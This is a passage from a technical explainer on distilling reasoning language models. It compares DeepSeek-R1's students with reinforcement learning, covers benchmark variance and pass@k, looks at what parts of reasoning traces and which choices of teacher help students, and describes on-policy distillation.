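| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 84.8 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 97% | 76% |

The last row shows that the share retained can be misleading. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 97% of R1's score on MATH-500, but its undistilled relative already reached 87% of R1's score. On AIME, where the relative scored only 16.7%, distillation clearly accounted for most of the student's score. For the smallest student, distillation closed just a quarter of the AIME gap between its undistilled relative and R1. These figures may slightly overstate the effect of distillation, because Hochlehnert and colleagues let the two Qwen2.5-Math models write at most 4,096 tokens and their students 32,768.

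This table omits code scores because LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, and scores from different papers don't match. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 59.1% in Li, Cao and colleagues' tests and 41.9% in DeepSeek's. Li, Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces. In their tests, its code score rose from 48.9% to 57.0%, while its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

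### How much a 30-problem test can show

The same QwQ model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 in one of these papers and 50.0% in the other. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model that samples its answers will solve a different number on each run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest deviations on the small tests. Moving a model to a different computing cluster could change its AIME score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

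DeepSeek averaged 64 runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues got similar results, with 28.7% for the smallest student and 52.3% for the 7-billion-parameter one, against DeepSeek's 28.9% and 55.5%. But averaging more runs doesn't add problems to the test. The 32-billion-parameter student's lead of 2.6 points over the 70-billion one is less than one problem is worth, so it doesn't show that the smaller student reasons better.

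A more serious worry is that the students had seen the problems, or similar ones, in training. AIME 2025 took place after the students were released. The 7-billion-parameter student beat its starting model by 30.3 points on that exam, compared with 31.6 on the 2024 exam, and the smallest student beat its own by 16.6 points, compared with 17.4. All the scores were lower in 2025, but the gain from distillation was nearly the same, so it can't come mostly from memorised answers.

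### Could the small models have learned without a teacher?

R1 learned to reason largely by trial and error, and in principle a smaller model could do the same. DeepSeek tried this by training Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32-billion-parameter student, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
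|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by between 3 and 26 points. The reinforcement learning run had ample practice, making more than 5 million attempts at 512 per step. But each right-or-wrong mark supplied at most one bit, or about 5 million bits in total, whereas the distilled student read 4.3 billion tokens, most of them worked reasoning.

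The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took 512 graphics processors about 278 hours, or about 142,000 processor-hours, on top of pretraining. Producing the students' data took another 5,000 processor-hours. Someone who downloads R1 doesn't have to repeat any of this work, but the first developer has to do all of it. DeepSeek says that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

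The case for a teacher looks even stronger for smaller models. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the answers longer and more repetitive without a meaningful gain on AIME. It later worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have picked up reasoning traces from the web. The distilled student of the same size scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer model.

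DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled students, though it expected this to help substantially. Others tried it on the smallest student, and Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the resulting models. Most were not clearly better than the student they started from. The exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with the student's 22.3%.

More recent work also suggests that distilling from a strong teacher isn't always more efficient than reinforcement learning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for R1. With little compute, students consistently caught up with the teacher only when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

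### New problems solved, or old ones solved more often?

A student might score higher because it can now solve problems that were beyond its starting model. Or it might just be more reliable on problems that the starting model already solved now and then. Single-attempt accuracy can't distinguish these, so researchers use pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, then for that problem

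pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the model's score is the average over all problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first is better in a single attempt, 60% to 50%. With 256 attempts the second is almost certain to solve all three, while the first has only a 54% chance on the third problem, so its pass@256 is about 85%.

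Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, so it can overstate how often a user gets a correct answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 80 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking for each of 120 competition problems. At least one answer was correct for 91.7% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 78.3%.

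A trace can convey both patterns of reasoning and knowledge of the subject, and Kim and colleagues used pass@k to separate the two. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with R1's smallest student, which was trained from it, and with a student they trained themselves. For their own student, they had the base model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the student trained on up to four correct solutions per problem. Kim and colleagues argue that because the base model could already solve all of these problems, the solutions taught the student how to reason but gave it no new knowledge.

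Their student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500 in single attempts, but with more attempts the base model overtook it. R1's student stayed ahead throughout. On AIME 2025 it solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), against 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts.

The difference was clearest on the hardest problems. The base model solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The student trained on reasoning patterns alone never solved 7 of them, while R1's student never solved only 2. Reinforcement learning had the same weakness as training on reasoning patterns. It raised the base model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2% but left pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, at about 97%. A problem contributes nothing to the update when every attempt at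 it fails, so the easier problems determine how the weights change.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation makes new problems solvable only when it brings new knowledge. Their finding that accuracy can rise without any new problems becoming solvable is solid, but the role of new knowledge is less certain, because the two students differ in much more than knowledge. R1's student was trained on about 800,000 samples from a stronger teacher, while Kim and colleagues' own student was trained on at most 30,000. A solution may also contain a method that is new to the base model, even if the model could already solve the problem. And the gap on AIME 2025 is four problems. Every answer on that exam is a whole number below 1,000, so a model could guess some correctly in 256 attempts.

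The line between the two kinds of gain also depends on the number of attempts. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) defines a "knowledge gap" as a problem that the teacher solves at least once in eight tries and the student never solves, and a "precision gap" as one that the student solves sometimes but less often than the teacher. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight tries about two times out of three. Many of the problems counted as knowledge gaps are therefore ones the student can solve.

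Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the way an answer is written matters, even among correct answers to the same problems. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test score by 0.8 points. A copy of the model had been trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning the base model on that copy's correct answers to the same training problems raised its score by 11.6 points, almost to the copy's level.

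### Which part of a trace teaches?

To find out what a student learns from a trace, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The average in the table also includes AMC 2023, another small competition set.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 84.8 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
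| Correct and intact | 40.0 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers (separate traces) | 30.0 | 88.6 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 85.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All sentences with phrases like "wait" removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 13.3 | 79.2 | 45.4 | 49.5 |

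Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps has minimal impact. The part about structure is convincing. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain from training, and on MATH-500, which has enough problems to give a reliable result, it left the student worse than before training. Training on a clean final solution without the working was worse still. When they deleted two thirds of the steps, the student copied the style of reasoning without the benefit. It used reasoning phrases 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5%.

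"Minimal impact" is too strong a claim about the content of the traces, though. Intact traces raised the average by 9.6 points. Wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third, and randomising 70% of the digits removed almost half of it. Most of the loss from wrong answers comes from three AIME problems, so it could be partly noise, but the test is also too noisy to show that the loss is small.

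Yu and colleagues ran a larger version of the wrong-answer experiment. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these, 22,222 had correct answers and 25,778 had wrong ones, and the researchers trained separate students on each set. Across several models and five mathematics tests, students trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain. The comparison is not perfectly even, because hard problems supply more of the wrong traces and easy problems more of the correct ones. A trace with a wrong answer can also consist mostly of sound steps. Still, the students evidently weren't just memorising, since Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on wrong answers, went from about 13% to 34.6% correct on the same problems whose wrong answers it had studied.

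The variety of problems also mattered little. When the total number of sampled traces was held about constant, training on 500 problems gave almost the same results as training on 16,000. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as they did with randomly chosen problems. Yu and colleagues infer that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise its existing knowledge into sustained, step-by-step work.

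This fits Kim and colleagues' results better than it might seem, because Yu and colleagues measured only average single-attempt accuracy, which also rose when Kim and colleagues taught reasoning patterns alone. No study has yet shown that training on wrong traces or easy problems lets a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. R1's smallest student did solve problems that its starting model never solved, so its 800,000 training samples must have given it something more, whether knowledge, harder problems or far more practice.

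*Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled work in which explanations written to fit a known answer made worse training data, even though the answer was right.

Longer reasoning traces seem to help students if the training loss is suitable. Yu and colleagues compared traces averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens, the longest full of words like "wait" and "alternatively". With the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the next token in the trace, students improved as the traces got longer. With a simpler loss, −p, they did better than with the standard loss on the short traces but much worse on the longest. The gradient of −log p is 1/p times that of −p, so the standard loss puts far more weight on tokens with low p. Yu and colleagues argue that many of these tokens in a long trace mark the points where the reasoning backtracks or tries another approach, and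 that a student that doesn't learn them fails to keep its reasoning on track. Two of their students trained with −p on the longest traces wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 with the standard loss.

### How the scores look now

Smaller models have since overtaken R1's students. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct averages 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026 in single attempts. R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests and 39.0% on AIME 2025 in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely by distillation from larger ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, averaged 75.6% in single attempts in Hariri and colleagues' tests, on a set that combines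 AIME 2024 and 2025 with problems from two other 2025 competitions.

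## Why can a stronger teacher produce a weaker student?

DeepSeek taught all six of its students with the same reasoning traces. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 teachers. Each teacher wrote three traces for each of the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's traces, for a total of 55 pairings. The table shows some of the results, with scores averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1 here is an updated version from May 2025.

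| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Teacher's own score | Tokens per trace | Qwen3-14B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 | 12,078 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235 | 91.2 | 12,571 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 | 2,552 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 | 9,070 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
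| Magistral-Small | 24 | 71.0 | 10,993 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 | 3,643 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 82.5 | 10,474 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 | 13,146 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |

Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.6 with DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher and 33.3 with a weaker 4-billion-parameter teacher. It scored only 22.9 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that scores 88.3 itself, and 30.6 with Magistral-Small, the weakest of the 11 teachers. Qwen3-14B, however, scored within 0.3 points of its best result when R1 was the teacher.

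The rank correlation between the teacher's score and the student's was 0.49 when the student was Qwen3-14B and close to zero when it was Qwen2.5-3B. Teacher size was not a reliable predictor either. Under the law of capacity gap, the best teacher for a 7-billion-parameter student would have about 18 billion parameters, but GPT-OSS-20B was the third worst teacher for Qwen2.5-7B. All 11 teachers scored at least 71, however, so teacher strength may matter more when teachers' scores differ more widely.

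A student might do badly with a strong teacher because the student is too small to carry out the teacher's reasoning, because the teacher writes in an unfamiliar style, or because the student has seen too few traces to learn that style. Trace length can't be the full explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote the shortest traces and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the longest.

### Improbable tokens that still rank highly

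Yang and colleagues looked for a way to predict, before any training, which traces would suit a student. They ran each trace through the untrained student and recorded two numbers for every token t, given the text c before it:

surprisal(t) = −log p(t | c)

rank(t) = 1 + the number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than t

Surprisal is the usual training loss for one token. Rank shows where the token stands among the alternatives, so the student's first choice has rank 1. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

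RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

and a lower value should mean a more useful trace. Here are three invented traces of four tokens each.

| Trace | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Total surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.13 | 3.5 |
| Improbable but highly ranked | 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 1, 3, 1, 2 | 4.53 | 1.5 |
| Foreign | 0.9, 0.001, 0.6, 0.01 | 1, 60, 1, 9 | 12.13 | 5.9 |

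The student would probably have written the first trace anyway, so it has little to learn from it. The second contains tokens that are among the student's likelier alternatives, though it seldom picks them. The third contains tokens to which the student assigns almost no probability.

Real traces differ in the same way. Nemotron-Super, another of the teachers, wrote "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", and the student, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked every token first or second among its predictions. GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Check no extra trick", and the same student ranked those four words 153rd, 504th, 18th and 1,414th.

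Yang and colleagues propose that a base model has several habits of writing, and that the best traces follow one it knows but rarely uses. They simulated a student that writes in its main habit 80% of the time and in a minor habit 20% of the time. Text in the minor habit had an average token-level ratio of 1.30, compared with 1.69 for the main habit and 2.23 for text unlike either. The simulation shows what ratio such text would have, but they assumed that this text teaches best. They say they have not found a theory from which the ratio would follow. Still, their explanation fits the evidence that distillation on reasoning traces largely teaches a model to organise what it already knows.

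### How well the ratio predicts a student's score

These are the measurements for Qwen2.5-3B on five of the teachers' traces.

| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank (capped) | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.89 | 2.55 | 2.86 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.82 | 2.46 | 2.99 | 33.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.61 | 1.86 | 3.05 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 2.79 | 3.10 | 29.6 |
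| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.35 | 5.31 | 3.94 | 22.9 |

Tokens from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had similar surprisal for the student, but R1's tokens ranked lower among the student's predictions. Across all 11 teachers, a lower ratio of token rank to surprisal went with a higher student score after training. The rank correlation between the ratio and the score, in absolute value, averaged 0.86 over the five students, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for token rank alone.

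The correlation of 0.86 probably overstates how well the ratio predicts student performance. It falls to 0.70 when ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100, and the researchers chose the cap when they already had these results. Much of the correlation also comes from the difference between the other eight teachers and the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4, which write short traces and teach badly. Among those eight, the published scores give an average correlation of about 0.74. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to compute the ratio for every student, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. The ratio therefore mostly measures a property of the traces, and to a lesser extent how well a trace matches a particular student.

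Selecting data with the ratio is a stronger test. For each problem, Yang and colleagues chose the trace with the lowest ratio from the 33 available. Trained on these traces, Qwen2.5-3B scored 34.8, compared with 27.9 for randomly chosen traces, and Qwen3-14B scored 78.6, compared with 70.2. Both scores were slightly higher than those from training on the best single teacher's traces. Between 45% and 77% of the chosen traces came from QwQ-32B, depending on the student.

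Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, ranked teachers differently from Yang and colleagues, using a similar collection of 5,000 problems and 11 teachers. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4 were among the best teachers for Qwen2.5-7B. Their students scored above 65% on AMC, while Magistral-Small's and Nemotron's stayed below 55%. Yu, Zhao and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over attempts and tests. This difference in scoring may explain some of the reversal, but the reversal still makes it hard to call GPT-OSS-120B a bad teacher in general.

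Yu, Zhao and colleagues' own score is high when the student gives the teacher's tokens low probability and concentrates its mistakes on a few alternatives. Training on traces chosen this way raised Qwen2.5-7B to 58.0%, compared with 50.9% for traces chosen by the rank-surprisal ratio. *MI-Distillation* (2026) also looks for tokens that the student finds unlikely but can still learn. The exact formula is evidently still unsettled, but all three methods reject both the most familiar traces and the strangest.

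Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, argue that scoring a whole trace hides the part that matters. They find where a student's own attempt goes wrong, ask the teacher for several corrections, and keep the one whose first eight sentences are most probable for the student. They reason that once the student gets past its mistake, the rest follows easily. This need not conflict with the preference for improbable tokens, because even an easy correction differs from what the student wrote and so leaves it something to learn.

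### Small students and long traces

An earlier experiment suggested that the student's size matters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote one set of solutions as long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, wrote a set of short ones. They also compared a large and a small teacher that both write short solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

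| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, while larger students learned more from long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The 3-billion-parameter student did best with a mix of one long trace for every four short ones, scoring 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. The evidence that small students also need small teachers is weaker. Of the ten students, only the two smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, scored more than a point lower with the large teacher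 than with the small one.

The gap depends on more than parameter count. It was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, than for the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the knowledge to follow a long argument. The tokens whose ranks changed most in training were words such as "wait" and "But", which suggests that the students were picking up the style of the traces.

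Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found the same in students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model in different proportions, and trained students only on problems that every teacher solved. The students picked up their teacher's reflective phrases but scored lower than before training in 41 of 54 settings. Scores rose as the teachers' traces got shorter, mainly because fewer of the students' answers ran into the length limit. But the pure chat model, which wrote short solutions, still left the students worse off in six of nine cases, so long traces were not the only cause of harm.

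### Too little capacity or too little data?

Both of these studies used small training sets, so their students might only have needed more data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the Valley* by training nine students on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. With 8,000 traces, accuracy fell even for Qwen2.5-14B, from 50% to 45%. Accuracy recovered with more traces, and sooner in larger students. The 14-billion-parameter student was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one was slightly above its own after 32,000. But two students never regained their original accuracy. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

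Too little data therefore explains the early loss in most students, while too little capacity is the likelier explanation for the two smallest. Luo and colleagues also show how a little training can be worse than none. On simple arithmetic problems, training Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 traces lengthened its answers from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. The same amount of training raised the share of answers containing reflection from below 5% to about 75% in the Qwen students. They had learned to write long answers before they could reason reliably through them. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the student never corrected its mistakes, it would get every step right 61% of the time in a 50-step answer and 5% of the time in a 300-step answer.

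Prefix recovery tests whether a student can finish a teacher's correct solution after seeing the first part. It isolates capacity more directly, because the solutions stay the same and only the student changes. Li, Guo and colleagues used 500 solutions that the smallest student found hard and 500 that it found easy. On the hard ones, a student with 0.6 billion parameters finished correctly 48% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 85% of the time. After seeing the first quarter of each solution, the smallest student did 66 points worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. After seeing three quarters, it did only 23 points worse, so much of its difficulty came well before the final calculation.

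This comparison somewhat favours the larger students, since the smallest student's weaknesses determined which solutions counted as hard. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar styles. A student that can't yet finish a solution might also still learn from it. In separate training runs, the students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters gained 4.3 and 2.6 points respectively on OlympiadBench from matching the full probabilities of the next larger model, while the 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing.

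### The same reasoning in a more familiar style

An experiment that isolates style has to keep the same student and teacher and change only the style of the training text. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, came close by having GPT-OSS-120B and its student, Qwen3-8B, write traces together. The student begins, typically with a connecting phrase such as "Okay, let's see". A small classifier marks where the connecting phrases end and the problem-solving begins, and the program discards whatever the student wrote past that point. The teacher then continues until the classifier detects another connecting phrase, and the two alternate in this way until the student writes the final answer. About 78% of the tokens come from the teacher.

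The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with 80,000 examples and up to nine passes through the data.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Written by the teacher | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Written by the student, with the teacher's answer to guide it | 51.5 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
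| Written jointly | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The teacher's own traces cut the student's OJBench score by more than half, while the joint traces raised it by a third. The student was the same in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference, and with 80,000 examples a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. The advantage of joint writing also grew as the teacher's style differed more from the student's, from 1.1 points with Qwen3-235B, a relative of the student, to 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. Traces that the student wrote alone made it worse, so a familiar style was not enough by itself.

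However, joint writing changes more than style. Phrases like "alternatively" mark changes of approach, so the student also affects when the reasoning tries something else. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the joint traces scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS-120B did alone, perhaps because the student's writing patterns led the teacher to finish sooner.

Qwen3-8B had also learned to reason in its own way, which a foreign style could disrupt. When Huang and colleagues started from the base model instead, the teacher's traces improved it, and joint writing added only 0.4 points on OJBench but 7.1 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. In on-policy distillation, the student writes everything, but some strong teachers are still unsuitable. Bao and colleagues' smallest student did best with a mid-sized teacher.

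Yang and colleagues' students were all base models, so a clash with earlier reasoning training probably doesn't explain much of their results. Training on 55,000 traces combined from all 11 teachers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 41.5, from 28.5 with the best-chosen 5,000. Qwen2.5-3B gained only half a point, and Qwen3-14B fell from 78.6 to 72.7. Llama 3.1 8B evidently needed more practice at reasoning, despite being more than twice the size of Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-3B, too little capacity or an unfamiliar style is a better explanation of why it did poorly with DeepSeek-R1. But the larger set mixed 11 styles, and Yang and colleagues did not try 55,000 traces from R1 alone.

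## Does a student learn better when the teacher corrects its own attempts?

Almost all of these students learned from finished traces, so they practised continuing a teacher's text, but in use they have to continue their own. If a student makes an early mistake that the teacher never would, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. More teacher traces are a poor remedy because a good teacher rarely makes the mistakes the student needs to recover from. On-policy distillation addresses the problem directly by training the student on text it wrote itself.

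### How errors grow with length

Song and Zheng trace on-policy distillation back to DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The theory of imitation learning gives a rough idea of how much the teacher's corrections can help. Suppose a learner copies an expert over T steps and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would reach. If the learner only copies the expert's demonstrations, its worst-case total error grows in proportion to εT², because one mistake can spoil every later step, and a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps left to spoil. If the expert also advises the learner in the situations the learner itself reaches, the total error can grow in proportion to εT instead.

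Suppose a student makes a mistake once in 10,000 tokens. If it never recovers, it will get about 48 tokens wrong on average in a 1,000-token answer and about 187 in a 2,000-token answer, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens. If it recovers within ten tokens, the averages are about 1 and 2.

Real models can often detect their mistakes, so the first student is a worst case. The better bound also holds only if the expert can continue well from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn from the expert's advice. Language models often fail to meet one of these conditions.

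### One round of training

Thinking Machines runs on-policy distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning software. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer in a single pass, which gives its probability for every token the student chose. It writes nothing itself.
3. The trainer scores each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
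4. The trainer updates the student on these scores, and the updated student writes the next answers.

With p for the student's probabilities, q for the teacher's and c for the text so far, the loss is the reverse KL added up over the student's own text:

L = average over student-written answers of Σₜ KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a | c) log [p(a | c) / q(a | c)]

The exact sum requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The usual shortcut uses only the token the student wrote, and estimates the sum from log p − log q for that token. Suppose again that the teacher's probabilities for three tokens are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The tokens' scores are +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Weighted by how often the student picks each token, the scores average −0.092, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed.

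The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the student writes the third token, the update lowers that token's logit and raises the other two in proportion to the student's probabilities for them. This raises even the second token, which the student already overuses, so the correction is right only over many samples. A more basic limitation, which Song and Zheng point out, is that the updates barely raise the logit of a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes.

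Trainers can reduce both problems by comparing the two models on several likely tokens at each position, though this may not be worth the trouble with a single, well-matched teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the one-token estimate did about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Comparing only the student's most likely token was clearly worse, because a small change in the student can alter which token that is.

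Scoring each token separately can locate a mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan, and treated the problem as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before.

### From MiniLLM to standard practice

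Yuxian Gu and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in MiniLLM (2023). They minimized the reverse KL divergence over whole answers, so the training signal for each token included its effect on later tokens. GKD, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, let the trainer mix student-written text with fixed text and choose the divergence independently of that mix. The method became widely known through Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller models were first trained on answers from larger ones, then wrote their own answers and were trained to match the logits of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. The report compares this second stage with reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter model.

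| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying teachers' answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better for a tenth of the GPU hours, although a developer must already have the larger teacher.

Thinking Machines reproduced the approach with Qwen3-8B-Base. Copying answers to 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then took it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolated from the copying results to estimate that copying alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation uses one-ninth of the compute if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher has to write them.

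In another test, the company trained a copy of the base model by reinforcement learning and then distilled that copy back into the original. Distillation reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning took 70, and the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so it compares the compute needed to pass on a good strategy with the compute needed to find one.

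By 2026 the method was routine in training reasoning models. Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 use it, and DeepSeek-V4 uses it to combine several specialist models.

### A stronger teacher that pulled its student back

The clearest evidence on when the method works comes from experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues with three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two are students distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third, JustRL-1.5B, is the smaller student after further reinforcement learning. When JustRL-1.5B taught the smaller student, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The same student did not improve when taught by the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model is slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B.

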